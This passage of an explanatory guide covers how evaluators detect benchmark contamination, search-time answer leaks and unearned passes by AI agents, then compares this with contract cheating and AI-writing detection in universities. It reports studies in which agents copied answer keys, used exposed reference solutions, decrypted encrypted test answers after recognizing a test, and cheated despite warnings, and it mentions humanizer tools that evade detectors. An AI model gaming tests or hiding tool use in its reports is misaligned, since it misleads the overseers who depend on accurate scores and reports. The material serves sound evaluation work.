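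Comparing drops in percentage points can mislead when the groups start from different levels. The pharmacists' odds of a right answer fell from 4 to 2.33, a factor of 0.58. If the model's odds had fallen by the same factor, from 9 to 5.25, it would have scored 84% on the new questions. It scored 76%, so by this measure its excess drop is eight points. With 200 questions in each set, the model's drop has a margin of error of about seven points, and the pharmacists' scores add some uncertainty. The hospital has grounds for suspicion, but it needs more questions before it can say much about the size of the effect.

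Both comparisons have weaknesses, so using both is safer. People and models can find different questions hard, as the Spanish medical exams showed. An older model is more likely to find the same questions hard, but it may be so weak that it fails nearly everything, and then its scores can't show which set is harder. A comparison would also help with the CharXiv result, because if the new versions were a little easier, the rise in scores could hide a small benefit from memory.

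### What to do with suspect questions

The hospital should decide in advance how it will treat each kind of evidence, so that nobody can choose the rule that gives the score they want.

| What the evaluator finds | What to do |
|---|---|
| The model recites a long question, or the developer confirms that the question and answer were in training, and there is no good comparison with new questions | Discard the question |
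| Scores drop on new questions by clearly more than difficulty explains | Rely on the new questions, and reweight them if some topics have become too rare |
| The developer confirms exposure, but a good comparison shows no extra drop | Keep the question and flag it |
| The only sign is a high probability or a reconstruction from the answer choices | Keep the question and flag it |

If the hospital is comparing models, it should discard a question for all of them even if only one recited it, so that every model is scored on the same questions. Discarding questions merely because they are familiar to a model would also remove many easy ones and make the score lower than it should be.

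Reweighting keeps the exam's balance of topics. Suppose 40 of 200 questions involve kidney disease and the hospital discards 30 of those. Kidney disease then makes up about 6% of the exam, down from 20%. Counting each of the remaining ten questions four times restores the balance, but a score of 70% on ten questions has a margin of error of about 28 points. If kidney disease matters to the hospital's decision, it should write more questions about it.

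The hospital can calculate the agent's score with and without the flagged questions. If the agent passes either way, the uncertainty about its training hardly matters. If it passes only with the flagged questions included, the hospital should test it on new ones before relying on it. Sometimes no fair replacement is possible. *Benchmark Contamination*, another of the outside summaries, reports that Anthropic left MMMU-Pro, a benchmark that uses images, out of its results for Mythos Preview because equivalent new versions were hard to make and the company couldn't measure the effect of contamination.

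## Finding out whether an agent looked up the answer during the test

Search-time contamination, in which an agent finds an answer key during the test, is easier to detect than training contamination because the trace lists the pages the agent opened.

Han and colleagues checked whether three search agents from the company Perplexity looked up answers during tests. They tested the agents on GPQA, SimpleQA (4,326 short factual questions) and Humanity's Last Exam (2,500 hard questions from experts in more than a hundred fields). Copies of all three, with answers, were on Hugging Face, a website where people share datasets and AI models. A program checked the address of every page the agents retrieved and counted a question as contaminated if an address contained both "huggingface" and the benchmark's name.

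By this measure, about 3.4% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, about 1% in SimpleQA and 2% to 4% in GPQA were contaminated for each agent. Access to the official copies of Humanity's Last Exam and GPQA was restricted, but other people had uploaded open copies, sometimes after removing the marker string. In one trace the agent worked out an answer, found a different one in an uploaded copy and submitted that instead.

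One of the agents, Sonar Deep Research, was about 20 points more accurate on the contaminated questions in Humanity's Last Exam than on the others. The effect on its total score is much smaller:

rise in total score = share of questions contaminated × advantage on those questions = 0.034 × 20 ≈ 0.7 points

That hardly matters for a rough estimate of how good the agent is, but it matters more for rankings, since OpenAI's o3 scored only 2.2 points higher than its o4-mini on the same exam.

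The contaminated questions might also have been easier, so Han and colleagues blocked Hugging Face and ran them again. Accuracy fell by about 15 points. On GPQA, Sonar Deep Research had done no better on contaminated questions than on others, but it did worse on them once it lost access to the copies, an effect the simple comparison had missed.

They also ran each benchmark with search off, and with search limited to pages from before the benchmark's release. Search roughly tripled Sonar Deep Research's score on Humanity's Last Exam, and blocking Hugging Face removed only a little of that gain. The date limit removed more, so later pages must have helped. Some of those pages may have copied or discussed the questions, but others could have been new research that an agent may legitimately read. The date filter relied on the date recorded on each page, which is often missing or incomplete.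 The 0.7 points therefore cover only the leaks that were easiest to recognize. The rates may not apply to other agents, because those from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI almost never retrieved a Hugging Face page.

### Finding the question without the answer

A web address doesn't show what the agent read. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three types of leak. In a metadata leak, the search results include addresses that point to a benchmark or an exam-preparation site. In a question leak, the agent opens a page with the text of the question, or the passage it came from, but no answer. In an answer leak, the page also has the answer.

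One study tested an agent called Tongyi Deep Research on six sets of medical questions. A program checked page addresses and measured how much of each question's text appeared on the pages, and a language model judged whether a page gave the answer. On one benchmark that people had also labelled, the judge found 83% of the answer leaks with no false positives.

Leaks reliably helped the agent only when they included the answer. On MedMCQA, a benchmark built from Indian medical entrance exams, the agent found explicit answers to about 24% of the questions. It got about 95% of those right, against 85% of the rest. By the same arithmetic as before, the leaked answers added about 2.4 points to its score. The agent did worst, at 62%, on questions whose text it had found without an answer. Hard questions probably lead an agent to search for longer, which gives it more chances to come across the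 exam. For the same reason, a comparison of contaminated and clean questions could show no advantage even when leaks help.

Wang and colleagues tested an agent on 149 biomedical questions from Humanity's Last Exam and report that contamination can inflate scores by up to 4 percentage points. The figure seems to come from comparing the agent's score on all 149 questions (24.8%) with its score on the 77 that had no leak of any kind (20.8%). But the agent found explicit answers to only three of the 149, which could have added two points at most. Much of the difference may be due to which questions were in each group.

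Frequent leaks don't always inflate scores much. Gemini Deep Research, a commercial agent from Google, opened pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 questions from MedQA, a set of US medical licensing questions. It scored 99% with search and 97% without, so the leaks can't have raised its score much. The score without search may be so high because the underlying model was trained on the questions.

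### Measuring the effect of a shortcut

An evaluator therefore needs to know what the agent found, whether the agent used it, and how that affected the score. In *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026) include these steps in a method for checking what they call protocol validity. A test has protocol validity if an agent can't succeed without the ability that the test is meant to measure. The protocol includes the grading and everything the agent can read, change or get feedback from.

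In their account, a score becomes misleading in three steps. The test exposes information or control that offers a shortcut, the agent uses it, and the grader gives credit for the result. Suppose the hospital's agent opens a page with the answer key but bases its answer on the drug label, as it would have done anyway. The test exposed the answer, but the agent didn't use it. If the agent instead copies a wrong answer from the page and gets no marks, it used the shortcut but didn't gain any marks from it.

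An agent's score can be misleading even if the agent broke no rules. If web search is allowed and a single search can find the full solution, the test no longer measures independent reasoning. Scores can also be misleading because the grader is faulty, as in one case where it gave full marks to an empty submission.

Shao and colleagues measure the damage with a simple subtraction:

G = score with the shortcut − score without it

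Their example comes from Frontier Science, a benchmark of research problems scored from 0 to 1. Agents often found the paper behind a problem and copied its solution. Runs that closely matched the paper averaged 0.850, and the others averaged 0.403:

G = 0.850 − 0.403 = 0.447

More than half of the higher score therefore came with access to the paper. Shao and colleagues describe this as a comparison on the same tasks, but if the agents happened to find the paper in some runs and not others, they may also have been more persistent or more capable in the runs where they found it. Rerunning the tasks with the paper blocked would give stronger evidence. In the five cases where Shao and colleagues had a suitable comparison, G ranged from 0.45 to 1.00. These are individual cases of serious failure and don't show how much a typical benchmark score is inflated.

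The team audited 2,385 traces from 15 benchmarks. It found misleading scores in 67.0% of the Frontier Science traces and 66.7% of those from AutoLab, a benchmark of research and engineering tasks. No other set of traces exceeded 21.7%, and five had none. For five benchmarks, the team audited traces it had already selected as suspicious, so the rates for those five don't show how common the problem is in the whole benchmark.

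A language model made the initial judgments. For each score it judged misleading, it had to cite the relevant places in the trace, the submitted work and the grading record, and a program rejected citations to things that didn't exist. The results matched human labels on all 21 traces from one benchmark, including some in which an agent had read a hidden file without using it. On 53 Frontier Science traces, the audit flagged 29 of the 38 copied solutions, a sensitivity of 76%, and two of the 12 genuine ones. So 94% of the solutions it flagged were copied, but that percentage would be lower on a benchmark where copying is rare, because false alarms would make up more of the flagged solutions.

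### Auditing the passes

Agents that write software can also get an unearned pass, which means the grader accepts a result although the agent didn't properly do the intended task. In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) looked for unearned passes in 3,810 passing traces from five benchmarks. The researchers work for Scale AI, which built some of the five.

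Researchers separated unearned passes into confirmed violations and other cases. A confirmed violation requires evidence that the agent knowingly used a specific shortcut, and that doing so affected its grade or was meant to. Other unearned passes may only show that the grader is weak. For example, a grader passed one agent that wrote all seven required software tests but put them in a new file, although the grading instructions required an existing one.

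A program first searched each trace for warning signs. One language model then gave a verdict, a second challenged it, and another settled any disagreement. This process changed 7.9% of the verdicts.

The most striking results are for SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of programming tasks from real software projects. Agents could reach the reference solutions in some of the test environments, and many of the confirmed violations involved using them. In this table, a task counts as a violation if any passing attempt at it was a violation.

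| Model | Attempts per task | Passed tasks compared | Tasks with a confirmed violation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 49 | 12 (24%) | 15% to 38% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1 | 49 | 36 (73%) | 60% to 84% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 | 36 | 4 (11%) | 4% to 25% |
| GPT-5.1 Codex | 1 | 104 | 2 (2%) | 1% to 7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 | 104 | 71 (68%) | 59% to 76% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1 | 96 | 0 (0%) | 0% to 4% |

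The numbers differ too much for chance to explain, but there are other reasons to doubt that newer models learned to cheat and that the newest ones then stopped.

The models took the test with different surrounding software and different access to the network and the reference solutions. A model can't use a solution without access to it, so the falls to 11% and 0% could partly reflect changes in the test environments. Luo and colleagues say they don't attribute the falls to better alignment.

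Opus 4.7 also had three attempts at each task, which gave it more chances to commit a violation. If each of three passing attempts had an independent 9% chance of being a violation, about 25% of tasks would have at least one (1 − 0.91³). Its single-attempt rate was therefore probably below 24%, and the rise to Fable 5 may have been steeper than it appears in the table.

The violation rate covers only passed tasks, so it can also change when the set of passed tasks changes. A model that stops copying solutions may fail the tasks it used to copy, and those tasks then drop out of the calculation. Fable 5.1 passed 36 of the 70 tasks it attempted, while Fable 5 had passed 52. On the 36 tasks that both passed, Fable 5 had violations on 24, or 66.7%, against 11.1% for Fable 5.1. The change in tasks therefore accounts for only about six points of the fall from 73%.

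Violation rates on the other four benchmarks were much lower, with no model above 13%. But a model with few violations can still have many unearned passes. On SWE-Bench Pro, GPT-5.1 Codex had two confirmed violations and 29 other unearned passes, so about 30% of its passes were unearned.

People also find these judgments difficult. Two of the researchers independently labelled 39 traces. They agreed on 34 (87%) when they only had to separate legitimate from unearned passes, and on 31 (79%) when they also had to identify violations. Most of the traces fell into one category, so two people labelling at random in the same proportions would have agreed on the simpler question about 83% of the time. After correction for chance, the researchers' agreement was 0.25 on the simpler question and 0.54 on the harder one, where 1 is perfect agreement. The same researcher was stricter in every disagreement,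 which suggests that the two had different thresholds for calling a pass unearned. The automated process matched their labels on all 31 traces where they fully agreed, but these were presumably the clearest cases.

### When memory passes for search

An agent can also seem good at searching when it mostly relies on memory. It may already suspect the answer and use the web to confirm it. Anyone who wants to know whether the agent can find something new would then overestimate its ability to do so.

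*LiveBrowseComp* (2026) investigates this with BrowseComp, a benchmark of hard-to-find facts. Without tools, the best model answered 44.5% of the questions correctly at least once in four tries. With search, more than half of the agents' queries started from something the model came up with itself. When a search returned supporting evidence, the agents used it less than a third of the time.

In another experiment, researchers removed every document that supported the correct answer from the collection that six models searched. The models' average score fell to 6.2%, from 26.1% without search. *LiveBrowseComp* interprets this as a sign that agents use search to confirm guesses and go wrong when they can't. However, many of the remaining documents had been included because they looked relevant, so they could easily mislead an agent that trusted its sources. Either way, these agents often abandoned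 answers that they could have given from memory.

The researchers then wrote 335 new questions, each of which depends on at least one fact from the 90 days before they built the benchmark. They left out widely reported events and checked that older pages couldn't supply the answer. Without search, all 11 models they tested scored below 2%. With search, the models scored between 28% and 43%, compared with 51% to 77% on BrowseComp. Nine of the 11 dropped by 27 to 36 points.

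The new questions don't seem to have been harder to search for. People using only web search solved 30% of a sample from BrowseComp and 31% from the new set. The difference of differences from the previous section is useful here. GPT-5.4 fell from 72.1% to 43.2%, while people gained a point:

(72.1 − 43.2) − (30 − 31) = 29.9 points

Losing the help of memory is a good explanation for most of that.

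The ranking changed too. DeepSeek v3.2 had the lowest BrowseComp score, 51.4%, but fell only to 37.6% on the other test. GLM 5.1 fell from 68.0% to 33.9%, below DeepSeek. The correlation between the models' ranks on the two tests was 0.74, compared with 0.87 between BrowseComp and its Chinese counterpart. With only 11 models, the difference between those correlations could easily be due to chance, so this is weak evidence that BrowseComp ranks search ability badly.

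Using memory this way isn't cheating. But the hospital will also need the agent to handle drugs approved after its model was trained, so some test questions should depend on new labels.

### What a fixed collection gains and loses

Some of these problems are easier to control if the agent searches a fixed collection of documents. In *BrowseComp-Plus*, Chen, Ma and colleagues built one for 830 of BrowseComp's 1,266 questions. An OpenAI model suggested web pages that supported each answer, and 14 students spent more than 400 hours checking them and looking for missing evidence. The researchers then added pages that looked useful but weren't, bringing the collection to 100,195 documents.

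Because every agent searches the same documents, evaluators can measure how much the search engine affects an agent's score. GPT-5 answered 55.9% of the questions correctly with an older keyword search engine and 70.1% with a newer one that compares meanings. The newer engine raised Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy from 14% to 37%. On the open web, an evaluator could easily mistake such a gap for a difference between models.

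Researchers can also find out why an agent fails. GPT-4.1 scored 14.6% with the older search engine, but 93.5% when given all the supporting documents. It could nearly always work out the answer from the right pages, so its main problem was finding them.

A model can still answer from what it already knows when the document collection is fixed. Without any documents, GPT-5 answered 26% of the questions correctly and o3 answered 20%, while most other models answered less than 5%. Chen and colleagues suspect that the two OpenAI models may have been trained on BrowseComp. An evaluator who uses a fixed collection therefore also has to run the test without tools to measure what the model already knows.

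The collection also leaves out much of what makes the web difficult, including interactive pages, images and many PDFs. It may contain useful documents that nobody labelled as evidence, and it may favour pages that the model o3 finds easily, because o3 suggested them. A larger collection could make the search more realistic. *CORE* (2026) tests agents on BrowseComp-Plus questions with 553 million web documents that other people collected independently of the benchmark.

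Even a carefully chosen collection can contain test answers. In tests by Wang and colleagues, Valyu, an agent that seems to search selected sources such as the medical database PubMed, opened no leaked answers on 100 MedQA questions. But on a different benchmark, whose questions came from PubMed articles, its leakage rate was 78%. Before the test, the hospital should check its own drug database for documents, such as teaching handouts, that contain worked answers to the exam.

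### From the first run to a final score

The hospital should start with the run without tools, in which its agent got 62% right.

For the search run, the evaluator can block known copies of the exam, dataset sites and pages that quote the questions. It should use several filters, because blocking one site leaves copies elsewhere. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports that answers to BrowseComp had leaked through academic papers, blog posts and discussions of software. It also describes cases in which the model recognized the test and obtained answers that the test's designers had encrypted, so the evaluator shouldn't assume that an answer is safe because it takes effort to reach.

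Telling the agent not to cheat helps but isn't enough. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models cybersecurity tasks with and without such instructions. Under the strictest warning, eight models still produced unearned passes.

The hospital then audits the trace of every correct answer. A program can search the pages the agent opened for the wording of the question, and a language model can check whether the agent used what it found. Two people should independently label a sample of both the answers the software flagged and those it cleared. The audit requires full traces, so the hospital should ask for them before it buys an agent. Some commercial systems provide only a summary and a list of pages, which makes it hard to tell when the agent settled on its answer.

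If the audit finds a leak, the hospital should repair the test and run it again. Checking that the agent's original steps now fail isn't enough. On one programming task, Luo and colleagues blocked the known route to protected material and confirmed that it no longer worked, but in a fresh run, one of seven attempts reached the same material another way. After they removed the remaining copy, none of the next attempts found it.

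A fresh run also shows whether an agent can still do the task honestly. After a repair to another task, only one of the new attempts passed. If none pass, the repair may have removed something a legitimate solution needs, or the task may be very hard. The hospital should have a person solve the task under the new conditions before using it again.

The hospital also has to decide what to do with correct answers that the agent copied. Suppose the audit finds that the agent copied 60 of its 168 correct answers from web pages. The hospital blocks those pages and asks the 60 questions again, and the agent gets 33 right.

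| Treatment of the 60 unearned passes | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as correct | 168 ÷ 200 | 84% |
| Score them as zero | 108 ÷ 200 | 54% |
| Drop those questions | 108 ÷ 140 | 77% |
| Run them again | (108 + 33) ÷ 200 | 70.5% |

Giving the agent zero on the questions whose answers it copied assumes it would have failed all of them. Here that puts its score below the 62% it got without any tools, which greatly underestimates what it can do. A zero makes more sense if the hospital wants to know how often the agent answers correctly while following the rules.

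Dropping the questions makes the score too high in this example. The agent copied answers mainly to questions it found difficult and got 38 of the other 40 posted questions right, so the remaining exam is easier. Dropping questions also gives each agent a different set, which makes comparisons unreliable.

Running the questions again gives the best estimate, 70.5%, which is close to the agent's 70% on the questions whose answers were never online. On the 100 posted questions, the score falls from 98% to 71%, so G is 27 points. If the hospital can afford it, it should run all 200 questions again, because an audit may miss some of the copying, and the repair will stop the agent from copying in those cases too.

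When a rerun is impossible, the evaluator can at least show how much the score depends on the treatment of unearned passes. In the cybersecurity study by Kouremetis, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average before any warning. Counting unearned passes as zero reduces that to 26.1%, while excluding them gives about 31%. A buyer who would only accept an agent that scores above 35% therefore couldn't rely on the original score.

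## Finding out who did the work, with evidence from contract cheating

Unlike an agent, a person who hands in an essay usually leaves no record of how they produced it. Even an accurate, original and well-argued essay may be no evidence about the person who submitted it, because somebody else may have written it. Universities have studied this for years as contract cheating, and AI has now made it a problem for almost any work people do unsupervised.

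### How much work students buy

Nobody has a reliable count of contract cheating. *Can training improve marker accuracy at detecting contract cheating?* (Dawson and Sutherland-Smith, 2018) cites a review of surveys in which 15.7% of students questioned since 2014 admitted to paying someone else to do their work. The average across all 71 samples in the review, which go back to 1978, was 3.5%.

Both figures depend on students admitting that they cheated. Most samples consisted of volunteers, and the median response rate was 17% among the samples with enough information to calculate one. Researchers reported promising anonymity in fewer than half of the samples. Students who have bought work have a reason to ignore such a survey, so the true figures are probably higher. The apparent rise is harder to interpret, because the larger surveys mostly came from North America, while the recent ones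 with high figures came from elsewhere.

The surveys also count students who have ever paid for work, whereas a marker needs to know what share of assignments were bought. If 15.7% of students each bought one of the 30 assignments in their degree, about 0.5% of all assignments would be bought. If those students each bought ten, the share would be about 5%.

### What markers notice

Markers who aren't looking for bought work seem to miss it. Dawson and Sutherland-Smith describe two earlier studies in which markers graded assignments from essay-writing websites without knowing that the research was about cheating. One study used 26 history assignments, most of which passed. The other had ten markers grade two assignments. None of the markers suspected contract cheating. Turnitin, a program that compares essays with existing text, found nothing worrying in 23 of the 26 history assignments, which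 makes sense if the sellers wrote them to order.

Markers do much better when researchers ask them to look for contract cheating. In a pilot study, seven markers each read the same 20 psychology assignments, six of which the researchers had bought. The markers spotted 62% of the bought assignments (the sensitivity) and cleared 96% of the genuine ones (the specificity).

Dawson and Sutherland-Smith then recruited 15 markers in psychology, nutrition, marketing and biology. Each judged 20 assignments from their own course, again including six bought ones. The markers then attended a three-hour workshop, where they debated four assignments that had misled people in the first round, learned which ones were bought and drew up a list of warning signs. Each marker then judged 20 new assignments. Sensitivity rose from 58% to 82%. Specificity rose from 83% to 87%, but that change was not statistically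 significant.

The workshop may not explain all of the improvement, because no comparison group judged both sets without it. Practice alone might have helped, or the second set might have been easier. Results also varied a lot between subjects. The two marketing markers caught only a third of the bought work before the workshop and made no mistakes after it. Dawson and Sutherland-Smith kept their own ideas about the warning signs out of the paper, partly because essay-writing companies could use them to improve their products.

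### Why most flags can be wrong

A specificity of 87% sounds high, but markers read many more genuine assignments than bought ones, so even a modest rate of false alarms adds up. The share of flags that are right depends on how common bought work is:

share of flags that are right = (sensitivity × share bought) ÷ (sensitivity × share bought + (1 − specificity) × share genuine)

This table applies the trained markers' figures to 1,000 assignments.

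| Share of assignments bought | Bought work flagged | Genuine work flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30%, as in the study | 246 of 300 | 91 of 700 | 73% |
| 5% | 41 of 50 | about 124 of 950 | 25% |
| 1% | about 8 of 10 | about 129 of 990 | 6% |

The researchers used so many bought assignments because they needed enough to measure sensitivity. In an ordinary course, where the share is probably much lower, most flags could be wrong. If students had bought 5% of the work, only 45% of flags would be right at the pilot's sensitivity of 62%, even with its better specificity of 96%.

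Adding a second marker would make flags more reliable. If two trained markers judged each assignment and made their mistakes independently, 68% of the assignments that both flagged would be bought, again assuming that 5% of all assignments are. But both would flag only 67% of the bought work, and their mistakes probably wouldn't be independent, because a genuine essay that seems odd to one marker may well seem odd to another.

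At a cheating rate of 5%, a university that treated every flag as proof would accuse three innocent students for each guilty one. A flag is a good reason to look at a student's drafts or ask about the work, but it isn't enough for an accusation. Dawson and Sutherland-Smith warn that it can be almost impossible to build a case even when the marker is sure.

### Work written by a chatbot

Students can now use AI instead of paying someone to do their work. In summer 2023, Scarfe, Watcham and colleagues submitted 63 pieces of unedited GPT-4 work to take-home psychology exams at the University of Reading, using accounts for 33 invented students. Real students submitted 1,134 pieces. *A real-world test of artificial intelligence infiltration of a university examinations system* (2024) reports that markers flagged four of the 63 AI submissions, so 94% went undetected. Markers mentioned AI in only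 two cases. The AI's grades were on average about half a degree class higher than the students'.

The markers didn't know about the experiment, and the marking systems had no AI detector. The study therefore measured what routine marking catches, much like the studies of unprompted markers and bought essays. The markers had also had less than a year to get used to ChatGPT's style.

Some people have since become very good at recognizing AI writing. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, asked people to tell magazine and newspaper articles from AI imitations on the same topics. Four people who rarely or never wrote with AI were fairly confident but did little better than guessing, catching 57% of the AI articles and wrongly flagging about half of the human ones. Five people who often wrote with AI caught 93% and wrongly flagged about 4%,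 and their majority vote was wrong on only one of 300 articles.

A university couldn't assume that any one experienced marker would do as well, because one of the five caught none of the articles that a newer model had written with instructions to sound human. The type of text matters too. *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) found that people chatting briefly with a person and a suitably prompted AI did no better than chance at telling which was which.

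The best detection software has also improved. In June 2026 the research institute Epoch AI tested three commercial detectors on 495 passages that people had written before ChatGPT existed. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of them, and Originality.ai flagged 4%. All three caught nearly everything that recent models wrote from a simple prompt. When a model had five passages by an author to imitate, the detectors missed 10% to 18% of its writing, and about a quarter of its scientific writing.

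These false-alarm rates would largely solve the base-rate problem. If a detector caught 90% of AI-written essays and flagged 0.5% of human ones, about 90% of its flags would be right even if AI had written only 5% of the essays. But *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) found that only Pangram could keep false alarms below 0.5% without losing accuracy. Epoch AI's human passages also came from well-known authors, and the detectors may have been trained on their work. *Universities cannot grade AI-era writing from the final paper* (Goldbach, 2026) cites a test in which seven detectors wrongly flagged 61% of 91 essays by non-native English speakers.

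A detector can also correctly identify AI wording and still mislead a university about who did the thinking. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) had a model polish 642 summaries of published research. Pangram flagged 64% to 80% of the polished versions, depending on when the originals appeared, and GPTZero flagged 38% to 49%. They then put the AI text through a "humanizer", a program that rewrites text to evade detectors. Fewer than 4% of the resulting versions were still flagged by either detector.

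Suppose a university lets students use AI to polish their essays but not to write them. Of 100 students, 60 polish their own work with AI, 30 don't use AI, and 10 submit AI-written essays that they have run through a humanizer. At the higher of Karr and colleagues' rates, Pangram would flag about 48 of the 60 students who only polished their work, and probably none of the 10 who broke the rule. The results may differ for student essays, since the study used research summaries and the model was told to rewrite the prose, which goes further than correcting grammar. But a more accurate detector wouldn't fix the problem, because it would still detect AI wording, while the rule is about who wrote the essay.

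### Whether cheating is the main problem

Dawson, Bearman and colleagues (2024), in *Validity matters more than cheating*, argue that universities should worry less about catching students who cheat and more about whether a piece of work reflects what the student can do. Definitions of cheating vary widely, and under some of them more than 90% of students cheat. The usual reasons for calling it wrong also have weaknesses. If cheating is wrong because students learn less, for example, it's hard to see why part-time jobs aren't wrong too. Dawson and colleagues think the strongest reason is that cheating leads a university to certify abilities it hasn't checked.

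On this view, a student who outsources part of an assignment gets no credit for that part, because the university has no evidence that the student can do it. The student may have to try again, and Dawson and colleagues would still allow sanctions in some cases. They also point out that measures against cheating can make an assessment less valid. Remote monitoring software can exclude some students, and an AI detector can give markers false confidence in the essays it clears.

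The argument works well for interpreting scores, but it gives less weight to fairness and honesty than many people would. Dawson and colleagues answer the complaint about fairness by saying that when universities grade against fixed standards, one student's unearned mark shouldn't affect anyone else's. They do acknowledge that graduates without the required abilities devalue other people's degrees, but an unearned mark can also disadvantage other students when an employer or training programme ranks applicants by their grades.

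Honesty is harder to fit in. Suppose a trainee pharmacist buys an essay, gets caught, and then passes a supervised exam on the same material. The hospital has good evidence of what the trainee knows, but it also has to trust the trainee's entries in the controlled-drugs register. Dawson and colleagues suggest that universities could assess ethical conduct as a learning outcome. But they acknowledge that a student who behaves well in an exam for fear of getting caught hasn't demonstrated integrity.

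The hospital can decline to rely on the essay whenever it has serious doubts about who wrote it, but it needs much stronger evidence to conclude that the trainee was dishonest. Even the lower standard can be unfair, because most of the people who have to redo their work may have done nothing wrong. It would be fairer to have everyone do a short supervised task.

### Changing the task

Corbin, Dawson and Liu (2025), in *Talk is cheap*, distinguish discursive changes, which are instructions that students can ignore, from structural changes to the task itself. A "traffic light" scheme, in which red means no AI and green means free use, is a discursive change. Real traffic lights are enforced by cameras and police, but a red label on a take-home essay doesn't stop anyone from using a chatbot. Corbin and colleagues call the sense of security that such schemes create an "enforcement illusion".

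The hospital would make a discursive change if it printed "do not use AI" at the top of a take-home case review, and a structural change if it had trainees review a new case in a supervised room, with the ward's drug reference but no AI assistant.

One way to apply this is to divide assessments into secured and open ones. In a secured assessment, the examiner controls who does the work and which tools they have. In an open assessment, people can use AI, and the examiner takes that into account when interpreting the result. A trainee might do most of their learning through open projects but have to pass a few secured assessments to qualify.

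Secured assessments cost money and exclude some people. Scarfe and colleagues note that universities kept take-home exams after the pandemic partly to save on space and staff, and partly because some students' health or responsibilities make it hard to attend in person. Supervision also doesn't prevent all cheating, and Dawson and colleagues cite evidence of more third-party cheating in exams than in assignments. A closely supervised multiple-choice test may also resemble the job less than a take-home project does. It therefore makes sense to secure only the assessments that important decisions depend on.

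If there is a large gap between someone's open and secured scores, the hospital shouldn't use the open score as evidence of what the person can do alone. The gap doesn't prove that they cheated, because it may just be their tool gain, or the effect of nerves and a time limit.

Sociologist Mark Carrigan objects to the way *Talk is cheap* dismisses attempts to clarify expectations. In *We need structural changes to assessment rather than discursive changes*, he argues that such attempts get people talking about AI and allow shared norms to develop, and that misconduct procedures can be better targeted once expectations are clear. There is some confusion to clear up, since Northeastern University's *Assessment in an AI-Ubiquitous World* describes research in which students had each worked out their own ethical rules for using AI.

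Carrigan's point is a good reason to have clear rules, which take little effort and help people who want to follow them, but it doesn't justify trusting a score that would be misleading if people ignored the rules. According to Dawson and colleagues, honour codes, in which people promise not to cheat, reduce cheating only very slightly.

### Drafts, version histories and disclosure at work

Professional work raises the same question when someone uses it to judge a person. If a pharmacist writes a new colchicine protocol with an AI assistant's help, the hospital can check the protocol against the drug label without knowing who wrote which parts. But before promoting the pharmacist for the protocol, the hospital needs to know what the pharmacist contributed.

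NeurIPS (2026), a leading machine-learning conference, faced this problem in its track for position papers, which argue for a point of view. Of 969 submissions, 273 got a score of 100% from the AI detector Pangram. The organizers explain that this score means the detector flagged every section of the paper, not that AI wrote every word. They decided to reject 178 papers and request evidence of "substantial human engagement" for another 123.

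Authors could offer several kinds of evidence, and each has limits.

| Evidence | What it can support | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts | The argument changed over time, and in what ways | Whether the person or an AI thought of the changes |
| Version history | When each passage appeared in the file, and what happened to it later | Whether someone retyped text from a chatbot, or understood it |
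| Disclosure of AI use | What the author admits to and takes responsibility for | Whether the account is complete |

A version history with one huge paste is suspicious, but the author may have written the text in another program. A long history of small edits is more reassuring, though less so than it used to be. Northeastern University says AI browsers can now complete assignments in a university's online learning system without the student's involvement, and an agent that can do that could presumably produce a plausible series of drafts.

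Disclosure reveals AI use only when people are willing to admit it. Nature's *AI tool detects LLM-generated text in research papers and peer reviews* reports that about 23% of abstracts in 2024 submissions to ten journals probably contained AI text. Fewer than 25% of authors, presumably of those who had used AI, disclosed it, although the rules required them to. If admitting to AI use brings more scrutiny, honest authors will bear most of it.

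Woodworth, Kharbach and Doe (2026), in *Validity Architecture for AI Integrated Assessment (VAAI)*, recommend asking only for as much evidence as the decision warrants, such as a revision log, a short written rationale or an oral defence for a sample of people. Asking for every keystroke would be intrusive and still wouldn't settle who did the thinking. They also suggest setting a "stop rule" in advance. For example, if someone can't explain the reasoning in their own analysis, the assessor stops treating the analysis as evidence that they can analyse.

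For the colchicine protocol, the hospital could ask the pharmacist to keep the main drafts and note where the assistant changed the recommendations. If the pharmacist's notes show that the assistant extended the clarithromycin ban to azithromycin, and that the pharmacist checked the label and removed the error, that is fairly good evidence of judgement. The hospital can strengthen that evidence by giving the pharmacist a new case under supervision.

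### Where the comparison with AI agents fails

Suppose the hospital's agent sends a patient's chart to a second model to calculate kidney function, then uses the result. A pharmacist who secretly got someone else to do this calculation in a test of unaided skill would be cheating. But if the second model will also be available on the ward, its help should count towards the agent's score.

Woodworth and colleagues describe a continuum from using a tool to having a proxy do the work, with many borderline cases in between. The comparison with contract cheating becomes useful again when the helper won't be available later. If a vendor demonstrates an agent with a stronger model than the one it sells, or has staff quietly correct the agent's answers, the hospital buying the agent is in much the same position as a university that has marked an essay the student bought.

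A false alarm is also less serious for an agent than for a student. A wrongly accused student may lose a degree, but a wrongly flagged agent only has to repeat the task with the suspect tool switched off, so auditors can flag agents on weaker evidence. However, if the trace shows that the agent used a tool it had been told not to use and then hid this in its report, the hospital has a reason to distrust the agent's other reports, even if the answer was right.

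## Asking follow-up questions

When a pharmacist hands in a correct case review, the hospital may not know whether the pharmacist worked out the answer or copied it. The hospital can learn more by changing the case and asking again, because a copied or recited answer may not fit the new facts.

Suppose half of the pharmacists who answered correctly understood the case and half copied the answer. On a changed case, perhaps 90% of the first group are right, along with 30% of the second, who guess well or know a little. Among those who get the changed case right, the share who understood is

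(0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 75%

A second changed case raises this to 90%, if guessing correctly on one doesn't make guessing correctly on the other more likely. A second follow-up that is very similar to the first adds less, so it's better to ask for different things.

### Five follow-ups to one answer

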